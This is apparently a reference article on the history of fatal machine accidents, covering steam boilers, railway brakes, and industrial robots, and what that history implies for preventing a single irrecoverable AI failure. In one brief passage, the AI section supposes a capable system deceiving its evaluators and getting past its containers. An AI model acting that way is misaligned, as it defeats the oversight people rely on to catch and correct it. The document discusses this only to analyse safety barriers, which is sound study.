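# Fatal machine accidents and what they imply for preventing a single catastrophic AI failure

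## Accidents, safety and the single catastrophic failure: the basic ideas

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, and the organisations that run them, from killing or injuring people or causing other serious losses. Much of its knowledge comes from accidents. When a boiler bursts or an aeroplane crashes, investigators work out why and designers change later models. Engineers sometimes call this cycle "fly-fix-fly", and accident rates in many industries fell as it repeated.

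In this cycle, somebody usually gets hurt before the machine gets safer. Societies have mostly accepted that for lifts and cars, but some failures must not happen even once. An accidental nuclear war is the usual example, and some researchers, among them the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argue that a failure of very advanced AI would be another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had less extreme cases in mind when she raised the problem. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) observed that a spacecraft may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build and only minutes to lose. She concluded that learning from accidents needs to be supplemented with more effort on "preventing the first one".

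### The vocabulary of accidents

An accident is an unintended event that causes death, injury or other serious loss, such as a car skidding on ice and hitting a tree. Engineers often define the term more broadly. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) defines an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, and the definition includes losses that an enemy causes on purpose.

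A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident if other conditions are met. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of the writer's child, who liked playing on cliffs and kept promising not to fall. He could not really promise to avoid that accident, because whether he fell depended partly on things outside his control. But he could promise to avoid the hazard, which was standing within a child's height of the edge with nobody below to catch him.

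Engineers control only some of the conditions that lead to harm in an accident. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, points out that the designers of a nuclear plant don't control the wind or, perhaps, the location of the nearest city. They do control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so they should work to prevent a release.

A near miss, or precursor, is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Safety+Health's *Understanding – and avoiding – near misses* describes a worker who slips and nearly falls off the roof of a two-storey house. It also quotes the US National Safety Council's view that warnings or near misses came before most serious losses. That may well be true, but it covers only the warnings that came before losses, and a manager facing a warning would also want to know how many similar warnings led to nothing. Near misses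 are still worth studying, because where even one accident would be unacceptable, they may be the only real events available.

Engineers have a few ways to keep hazards from turning into accidents. One is fail-safe design, in which the likely failures leave the system in a harmless state. HowStuffWorks explains that electromagnets hold a lift's brakes open, so the brakes clamp shut when the power is cut. Elisha Otis's lift brake of 1852 used the same idea without electricity. According to Otis' *High-Rise Safety Systems*, a slack rope released a spring that snapped into notches in the guide rails. Fail-safe design works only if the system has a harmless state to fall back on. A lift has one because it can stop, but an airliner at cruising height does not.

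An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless a safety condition holds. Most kitchens have an example in the microwave oven. According to *Microwave Ovens*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency requires every microwave oven to have two independent interlocks that cut off the microwaves the moment the door opens, plus a monitor that stops the oven if either interlock fails. The FDA has still received reports of ovens that appear to keep running with the door open.

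Two interlocks and a monitor are a simple case of defence in depth, which means arranging several protective layers so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. The name comes from the trench systems of the First World War, according to a history page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Defense in depth* calls for multiple independent layers, so that safety never depends on a single one, however strong. The same principle applies to garden swimming pools. *Key Points*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), recommends close supervision, a fence with a self-latching gate and, where the house forms one side of the barrier, an alarm on the door or a powered cover over the water.

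How much protection several layers give depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a pool has four layers, and each fails one time in ten when a toddler heads for the water. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose the family gives a party. The adults are talking, someone has propped the gate open for the guests, someone has switched off the alarm because it kept ringing, and the cover is off. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several layers at once. The chance of losing every layer is now close to the chance of a party, so the figure of one in 10,000 no longer applies.

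An irrecoverable failure is one after which nobody can correct the system or try again. Someone who loses a printed letter can print it again if the file still exists, but deleting the only copy of the family photographs is irrecoverable on a small scale. Every fatal accident is irreversible for the person who dies, but an air crash is not irrecoverable in this sense, because other people can still ground the fleet and repair the fault.

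Researchers who study learning algorithms face the same problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm and argues that trial-and-error methods work only if catastrophe is assumed to be impossible. An agent that can learn only by acting has no safe way to learn, since any action it has not tried might be catastrophic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) finds that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable. Both papers propose letting the agent ask a supervisor for help before it acts. This makes sense for a surgical robot with a surgeon standing by, but less so for a technology so new that no one yet knows which actions are dangerous.

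### Frequency and severity

Engineers usually combine an accident's frequency and severity into one number. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the language of safety, defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm and traces the idea to a 1711 paper by Abraham De Moivre. To calculate the expected value, one multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

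An imaginary machine, A, kills 1,000 people a year, one at a time. Another, B, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise harms nobody. The expected deaths from B are 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 a year, the same as from A, so the two machines are equally risky by De Moivre's definition.

They look very different to the people who live with them. B has a 0.999 probability of going a year without an accident, so its probability of going 30 years without one is 0.999^30, or about 0.97.

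| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance of 30 years without a death | practically none | 97% |
| Visible effect of a change that halves the danger | about 500 deaths the next year | chance of a clean 30 years rises to 98.5% |

The bottom row matters most for engineering. If someone makes Machine A safer or more dangerous, the change shows up in the next year's figures. With Machine B, an engineer could halve or double the danger and very likely not see any difference in a whole career. A manager who chose by track record would pick B.

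A long enough clean record could in principle settle the matter, but collecting it would take far too long. A machine exactly as dangerous as B would have to run for about 3,000 years before the chance of a spotless record fell to 5%. Thirty clean years can rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates of about once a decade or higher. Engineers who deal with rare disasters therefore turn to calculation, particularly probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. The quality of the estimate depends on how complete and accurate the list of events is.

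Many real dangers are A-type. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counts an average of 379 reported fatal drownings a year of children under 15 in US pools and spas. Each is a disaster for a family, and there are enough of them for officials to tell whether fences help.

Expected deaths also don't show whether people could correct the failure afterwards. A million deaths would be among the worst accidents in history, but survivors could still switch Machine B off. If the same failure killed everyone, or left people unable to switch the machine off, nobody could correct it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats reversibility and scale as separate dimensions of harm in *Name it to tame it*, a guide to defining AI incidents.

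A safety measure can also make accidents less frequent but more severe. Leveson's example is a strengthened pressure tank, which ruptures less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) bases its argument on this pattern. A rock climber who is certain to fall at some point is better off falling from four feet, so chalk that helps her climb higher leaves her worse off. The paper argues that, likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail, and does more damage the more powerful it is when it fails, then a safety measure that only delays the failure makes things worse.

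The logic holds, but it depends heavily on the word "certain". If the chalk sometimes gets the climber safely to the top, or if the delay gives her time to put on a rope, the conclusion no longer follows. The argument is still a useful warning about safety measures that only postpone failure.

### Four conditions for learning from accidents

Machine B is hard to learn from because its accidents are too rare. Even when an accident does happen, people can put the lesson to use only if four things are true:

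1. Society survives the accident.
2. Investigators can find the cause.
3. The fix carries over to the next machine.
4. The next machine resembles the last one.

These conditions are a frame adopted for this reference, not an established theory, and the later sections supply the evidence on each.

The condition of survival has been easy to meet for nearly every machine ever built. It requires that enough people and institutions remain after an accident to investigate it, and that they still have the power to stop or change the machine. An irrecoverable failure breaks this condition, and then the other three no longer matter.

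The cause of an accident is easiest to find when something has visibly broken, but often nothing has. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although, on Leveson's account, every part did what its specification required. Its landing legs produced a burst of spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the software interpreted them that way and shut off the engines too early. Leveson argues more broadly that safety and reliability are different properties, and that a system of perfectly reliable parts can still be unsafe.

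The fix then has to work on other machines. Otis's brake suits almost any lift that hangs from a rope, but other remedies do not transfer well. Engineers have long protected electromechanical systems by installing a spare copy of each vital part, since two copies seldom wear out at the same time. Leveson notes that this does not work for software. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first.

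A fix can still work on a new machine even when the machine's dangers no longer resemble the old ones. A seat belt protects the driver of an electric car as well as the driver of a petrol car, but long experience of petrol fires is a poor guide to battery fires. The faster designs change, the less past experience covers their dangers. Leveson wrote in 2012 that a basic discovery once took about thirty years on average to become a commercial product, but that products now reached the market in two or three years and might be obsolete in five.

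### AI models, agents and harm without moving parts

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on large amounts of data. Programmers write the training procedure but not the individual responses. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as producing text, images or audio, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

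An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model produces a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent's output can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do about it.

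Many traditional accident models begin with energy that escapes control, such as that of steam or a falling weight. A program has very little energy to release, but it can still do harm because people and equipment act on its output. The *STPA Handbook* counts a leak of sensitive information as a loss in its own right. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights as well as injury.

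Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, invented scenarios to show how this could happen. In one, a phone app that screens for skin cancer has learned mostly from northern European patients. It misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die. In another, a power company's software reads a few seconds of test data that show a huge surplus of electricity, shuts down several large plants and blacks out a region. In a third, a neighbourhood has been evacuated ahead of a wildfire, and navigation apps send drivers there because the roads are empty. These scenarios are fictional, so they are evidence only that software can lead to harm in a few steps. In each of them, the physical means of harm was in place before the software went wrong.

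Defence in depth has a counterpart in AI safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes an AI catastrophe as the failure of six barriers in sequence: technical alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend), evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. As with the swimming pool, the protection these barriers provide depends on whether one cause could defeat several of them together. For example, a system capable enough to deceive the people who evaluate it might also be capable enough to get past the people who contain it.

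## Steam boilers and railway brakes, 1816 to 1914

Nineteenth-century engineers had many steam boiler accidents to study, but for decades most people were wrong about the cause, and the early remedies did less than their inventors hoped.

James Watt ran his engines on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. He opposed higher pressures because he thought the risk of explosion unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines because they were more powerful and more economical. Leveson tells this history in a paper comparing steam engines with software, published in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). High-pressure engines first came into wide use on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

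### How a boiler explodes

Boilermakers riveted quarter-inch iron plates into a cylinder about 32 feet long, with a fire at one end. The water inside cools the iron as it boils. If the water falls too low, the fire heats plate with no water behind it, and the plate weakens until it can no longer hold the normal working pressure. Corrosion can also weaken the plate, more slowly, by thinning it. When the cylinder splits, the pressure drops, and water that was far above its normal boiling point flashes into steam.

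In December 1850, two of the four boilers on the steamboat Knoxville exploded at a New Orleans wharf. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts that the blast threw another of its boilers into the ladies' cabin of a nearby boat. The Knoxville's iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to the risk of dangerously low water in the boilers during stops. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but crews kept making steam to save time.

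Rivermen knew that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but not why. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. According to another popular theory, fresh water entering a boiler full of very hot steam turned to vapour at such high pressure that it burst the shell.

In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed some 60 people near Memphis. The House of Representatives asked for an inquiry, but Congress passed no law. The Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, and historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran a long series of experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

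The team proved that water did not break down into gases inside a boiler. Adding water to very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

### The early safety devices

That last finding helps explain why safety valves were disappointing. A safety valve is a lid that a weight or spring holds shut until the steam pushes harder than the weight or spring. It protects a sound boiler from too much steam, but a boiler with a softened or corroded plate can burst at a pressure too low to open the valve.

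Engineers added the fusible plug, a piece of lead set into the boiler that was supposed to melt when the boiler overheated.

Crews checked the water level with gauge cocks, small taps at different heights on the boiler. They opened each one to see whether water or steam came out. The Franklin Institute found that these taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. A seafarers' forum thread, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, quotes the historian John G. Burke's account of these findings. But steam clouded ordinary glass, and glass gauges became practical only around 1850, when makers developed alkali-free glass.

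The "doctor pump" dealt with low water most directly. It could feed the boilers while the boat stood at the dock. Rivermen called it the doctor because it cured the boilers' ills. Owners adopted it widely in the years just before 1852.

Leveson emphasises that the valves and plugs achieved little at first. Their makers publicised them heavily, but the number of explosions kept rising. She attributes this partly to engineers not fully understanding what went on inside a boiler, and partly to their assumption that owners and operators would be careful and competent. But many operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

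Official backing did not guarantee a good device either. The Evans safety guard used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of an unsafe boiler. One captain who saw the Knoxville explode offered to stand over boilers fitted with the guard and defy anybody to blow them up. The Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but according to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well. The engineers who had to work with it called it a "humbug", and their revolt ended its use by the early 1860s.

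### Did the Steamboat Acts work?

Congress passed its first boiler safety law in 1838, months after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, which was his only income from the work. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

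The law of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and pilots. No boiler was allowed to work above 110 psi. Boats had to carry an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), Burke credited regulation with the improvement. He argued that the unregulated system failed, the public demanded action, and a reluctant government learned to protect its citizens. Langlois and colleagues tested this account against new estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries). The last column below shows their death rates multiplied by their traffic figures.

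| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |
| 1829 | 125 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 1838 | 594 | 0.47 | 282 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.12 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 0.004 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.04 | 111 |

The worst year was 1830, with about 1.15 deaths per million person-miles, but it was an outlier. The rate was 0.08 the year before and 0.07 the year after. The fall of more than 95% between 1830 and 1860, when the rate was 0.04, therefore overstates the long-term improvement.

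The table also shows why travellers could feel that steamboats were getting more dangerous. More people died in 1860 than in 1825 because traffic had grown 55-fold, even though each mile of travel was about 15 times safer. The same estimates are consistent with Leveson's remark that explosions kept increasing, with about four in 1825 and 17 in 1848, but traffic grew 30-fold between those years. Some of the early improvements may therefore have worked better than the raw number of explosions suggests.

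Langlois and colleagues found no clear effect of the 1838 law, but they found a sharp drop in explosions and deaths after the 1852 law. They calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, and less than twice the actual rate by 1860. They concluded that the 1852 law mattered, but that boilers had been getting steadily safer without it through better machinery and perhaps better management. They also suggested that federally funded research may have done more good than the regulations.

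The law looks rather better in five-year averages. The explosion rate fell to a fifth of its 1825–29 level by 1847–51, and to a fifth of that by 1856–60. The second drop took nine years, compared with 22 for the first. Burke seems right about 1852, but he was too harsh on the decades before it.

It is hard to say how much of the later fall was due to the law itself, because doctor pumps and glass gauges were spreading at the same time. The Franklin Institute's findings were also becoming more widely known. The Institute had printed only 500 separate copies, but in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report containing long extracts from the findings.

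### Insurers, factories and the code of 1914

Steamboat disasters continued after the law passed. In April 1865, three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, nobody ever determined the cause.

A year later, a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which combined insurance with inspections, according to Design World. An insurer pays for the damage when a boiler bursts, so it has good reason to look for corrosion beforehand. Insurers also collected accident data. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) gives short accounts of the explosions a British insurer had on file.

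By then most of the danger was on land, where the 1852 law did not apply. Hartford recorded 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to records reproduced in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, while steamboats, tugs, dredges and similar craft had 15.

More than 2,000 American boilers exploded over the following decade, and ASME puts the number in service by 1890 at about 100,000. Even if that many had been in service throughout the decade, about one in 500 would have exploded each year. At that rate, a factory that ran one boiler for 20 years had about a 4% chance of an explosion.

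Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the later nineteenth century. According to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. The United States had about twice as many people and may have had more boilers per person, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 27-fold gap.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a five-member board, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed the board's brief set of rules, which included pressure limits. In 1914 ASME published a full code for the construction of stationary boilers and their working pressures. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits. John C. Parker, a boiler engineer in Philadelphia, accused ASME of "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and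 of trying to sabotage his company.

Boiler deaths are now rare. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted nine in 1998 and 21 in 1999, according to ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents*. FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report* (2002) gives 14 for 2000 and 12 for 2001. These totals even include deaths from pressure vessels that are not boilers. The code doesn't explain all of the decline, since factories also replaced steam engines with electric motors.

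The old causes still lead to boiler incidents, though low water now seldom kills anyone. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of incidents from 1992 to 1996.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her steam-engine paper in the early 1990s because she thought software was in much the same state as early boilers. Computer hardware had improved faster than the methods for writing dependable programs, just as steam engines had improved faster than the boilers that fed them. In her view, software engineers were too busy inventing new tools to test whether the existing ones worked. Some engineers were also removing physical interlocks and relying on software instead, which had already contributed to deaths from a radiation therapy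 machine.

Part of Leveson's answer was to keep programs simple. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had written a shutdown system for a nuclear plant in about 6,000 lines of plain code, which its engineers could check with formal methods as well as ordinary tests. The system then under review for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many for such checks.

Leveson also drew a lesson about how to oppose a dangerous technology. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam, and Thomas Edison later campaigned against high-voltage electricity, but neither man could stop the technology he opposed. Elihu Thomson, another electrical inventor, agreed that high voltage was dangerous and pressed for safety devices that would let people use it. Leveson thought Thomson's approach was more practical. She is probably right about most machines, but by her own account, Watt's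 campaign helped to slow the adoption of high-pressure steam in England, and public pressure forced manufacturers to add safety features.

Leveson noted one important difference between boilers and computers. Computers can control systems so destructive that even a few accidents may be disastrous.

### A brake that fails safe

Railways produced a safety device of the kind Thomson wanted. In 1869 George Westinghouse invented a brake in which the engine sent compressed air down a pipe to the carriages to press the brakes on. It was a great improvement on hand brakes, but Railway Wonders of the World explains that if the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brake was useless.

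A few years later Westinghouse reversed the arrangement. In his automatic brake, the pipe stays under pressure while the train runs, and each vehicle has its own tank of compressed air and a triple valve. Normal pressure in the pipe keeps the tank full and the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder and the brakes go on. The driver stops the train by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose or broken coupling also stops it. ASME calls the system fail-safe for this reason.

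Many railways did without automatic brakes. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children and other passengers left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with a non-automatic vacuum brake. The engine applied the brakes by sucking air out of a pipe, so a break in the pipe released them.

The train stalled near the top of a long slope. A railway clerk named Elliott, who was in charge, decided to take it on in two parts. When the crew uncoupled the front five vehicles, the other ten all lost their vacuum brakes at once. Only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held them. As the engine tried to start, it rolled back slightly and bumped them. They ran about a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next train.

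By early July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) transcribes the report by Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, who investigated for the government's Board of Trade. Hutchinson repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train and found that the hand brake could hold ten vehicles even after a bump. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the brake properly or a passenger had meddled with it, and he held Elliott most responsible because he had relied on it.

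Hutchinson's main remedy was an automatic brake, which did not depend on anyone being more careful. It would have engaged when the crew divided the train, and he thought it would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* the same year. The Act allowed the Board of Trade to order brakes on passenger trains that applied themselves if their connection failed. The Board could also order interlocks between points and signals, and the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it and would have held the second train at Armagh station.

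The American law of 1893 required trains to have enough power-braked cars for the driver to control the speed without hand brakes, and required cars to have automatic couplers, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) notes that this deadline was extended.

The automatic brake had existed for more than 15 years before British law required anything like it, and for about 25 before the first American deadline. Boilers took even longer. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments 16 years before the effective steamboat law, and American factory boilers had no ASME code until 1914, almost a century after the patent commissioner's count begins. His count to 1848, the western-river deaths from 1849 to 1860 and the Sultana deaths add up to more than 5,000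 people killed on American steamboats alone. Engineers could take that long because they were still able to build a better boiler after every explosion.

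## Factory machines and industrial robots, 1913 to 2026

In 1913, accidents at work killed about 23,000 people in the United States, or 61 in every 100,000 workers, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics count cited in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). The Bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives 5,070 deaths for 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. Most of the figures for the years in between come from the National Safety Council, a non-profit, and from the Bureau's *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013*.

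| Year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 61 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1933 | 37 | National Safety Council |
| 1970 | 18 | National Safety Council |
| 1980 | 13 | National Safety Council |
| 1990 | 9 | National Safety Council |
| 1995 | 4.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2013 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2024 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

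The rate seems to fall by almost half between 1990 and 1995, but the source of the figures changed between those years. CDC figures based on death certificates show a steadier decline, from only 7.5 in 1980 to 4.3 in 1995. Differences in counting might therefore distort the long series by a factor of about two, which is small compared with an 18-fold fall.

The improvement has since stalled. The annual rate stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 from 2015 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

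### Why work became safer

Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, gives much of the credit to laws that made accidents expensive. Around 1900, families recovered money for only about half of the workers killed in accidents, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. A federal liability law of 1908 raised what a railway paid for a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed compensation laws, which made employers pay a fixed rate for every injury, whether or not anyone had been negligent.

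Large companies then began to put guards on their machines and set up safety departments. Small companies paid much the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, and their safety improved less. That difference supports Aldrich's explanation, although large companies could also afford safety engineers more easily.

Other changes also reduced deaths, though safety was not their purpose. In older factories, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts that could catch a sleeve or an arm. Electric motors replaced much of this equipment. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were inexperienced. Many people moved from farms, mines and factories into shops and offices, which lowered the national death rate even where the old jobs were as dangerous as before.

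The CDC warns that the data only sometimes link a fall in deaths to a particular measure. The link is clearest in coal mining. Mine operators spread powdered rock over coal dust so that it would not ignite, improved ventilation and brought in electrical equipment that could not set off methane. Explosions killed an average of 477 coal miners a year in 1906–10 and fewer than three a year in 1991–95. Inspection probably helped too. A 1969 law greatly expanded inspectors' powers, and the death rate in coal mining fell by about half between 1966–70 and 1971–75.

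American factory work is now less deadly than the average American job. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives 2.0 preventable deaths per 100,000 workers in manufacturing in 2024, compared with 2.9 in all industries. Of the 5,070 workplace deaths in the federal count for that year, 213 were people struck, caught or crushed by running machinery, and 1,937 were people killed in transport accidents.

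### Guards and padlocks

Safety engineers first try to remove a machine's hazard, for example by redesigning a press so that nobody has to reach into it. If that is impossible, they put a guard between the worker and the moving parts, often with an interlock that stops the machine when the guard opens. Warnings and training come last, because they work only when people notice, remember and obey them.

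Guards no longer protect workers once someone opens them to clean, unjam or repair the machine. Before opening a guard, workers are supposed to switch off the power at the source, and each worker should fit a personal padlock to the switch and keep the key. They should then release any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised machine arm, and press the start button to check that nothing happens. Engineers call this procedure lockout. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued a general standard for it in 1989.

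A death at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015 shows why pausing a machine is not enough. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a driverless forklift that stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstacle, then started again by itself once the obstacle was gone. Investigators believe a 45-year-old warehouse worker pulled a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably crouching under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. With the plastic gone, the forks came down and crushed him.

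### Robert Williams, Kenji Urada and the Michigan die caster

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored its castings on racks five storeys high, and one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched them. On 25 January 1979 the storage system was, by one account, giving wrong stock counts, and someone asked Williams to climb into the racks and get the parts by hand. On the third level a cart hit him from behind and killed him. The system kept running, and his colleagues found him about half an hour later.

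Lockout would have stopped the carts, but Williams had gone in without it. Litton Industries, which made the system, blamed Ford for allowing this and for not sending him on Litton's training course. A jury decided in 1983 that the system had too few safety measures and awarded Williams's estate $10 million.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot on 4 July 1981. The robot had a safety barrier that cut the power when someone opened it. Urada jumped over the barrier, so the power stayed on. The interlock could not detect a person inside the closed barrier. He seems to have started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against the machine next to it. Other workers did not know how to stop the robot. After his death, the plant removed it and put up man-high fences around its other two robots.

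The best-documented early death happened in July 1984 at a die-casting company that Claims Journal (2019) places in Michigan. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated it for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, and reported their findings in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). The company had bought a used robot to lift hot castings out of a machine, dip them in a tank and put them in a press. Each cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

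Two horizontal rails and an interlocked gate separated the robot from the workers. But the barrier had a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other. The company had also installed a steel "safety pole" to stop the arm if it moved erratically.

The operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die casting. He had finished the manufacturer's week-long course three weeks earlier, and his instructors had warned him not to go near the robot while it was running. He went in anyway, over or through the rails or through one of the gaps, probably to clean scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. As the robot turned, its back end pinned him against the pole. It stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its program had no instruction to back away from an obstruction.

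Another worker heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues could not move the robot with its hand-held controller. The director of manufacturing finally freed the trapped man with a controller from another robot, but the man died five days later.

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's own behaviour may have been the main cause. That seems too hard on him, given what they found. They write that rails only warn people, whereas a fence can keep them out, and a company that leaves a gap nearly three feet wide next to an interlocked gate can expect someone to use it. Nobody at the plant had noticed the danger of the pole either. The company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps and, like the automatic brake after Armagh, did not require anyone to be more careful.

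This death resembled four earlier ones in Japan. All five victims were experienced and had gone in to fix something. In each case the robot struck the man from behind and crushed him against other equipment. News of such deaths had spread slowly. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) called the 1984 death the first documented robot fatality in the United States, even though Williams had died five years earlier in the same state.

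### Counting robot deaths

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the most careful American count. Layne searched the descriptions in the federal census of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, when roughly 5,000 Americans a year died at work. In 78% of the cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and 83% involved stationary robots. At least 59% happened during maintenance. Layne thinks he may have missed some deaths, because the census had no code for robots and some descriptions were very short.

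NIOSH (2017) had earlier announced a much higher figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more deaths in a period two years shorter. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) reports that these came from the same census. Layne excluded cases in which the word "robot" described the victim's usual job but had nothing to do with the accident. The most likely explanation for at least part of the gap is that the earlier count included such cases, but this is uncertain because the announcement did not give a method.

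The number of deaths barely changed while robots became much more common. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Worldwide, companies installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017. American installation figures would make a better comparison, but the risk per robot very probably fell. By the end of 2024, factories worldwide were using about 4.7 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

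More recent figures are patchy. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list of accident reports containing the keyword "robot", shows nine deaths from January 2019 to February 2024, one of them from natural causes. The other eight come to about 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's average. The list is not a full count, and some of these accidents may have had little to do with a robot.

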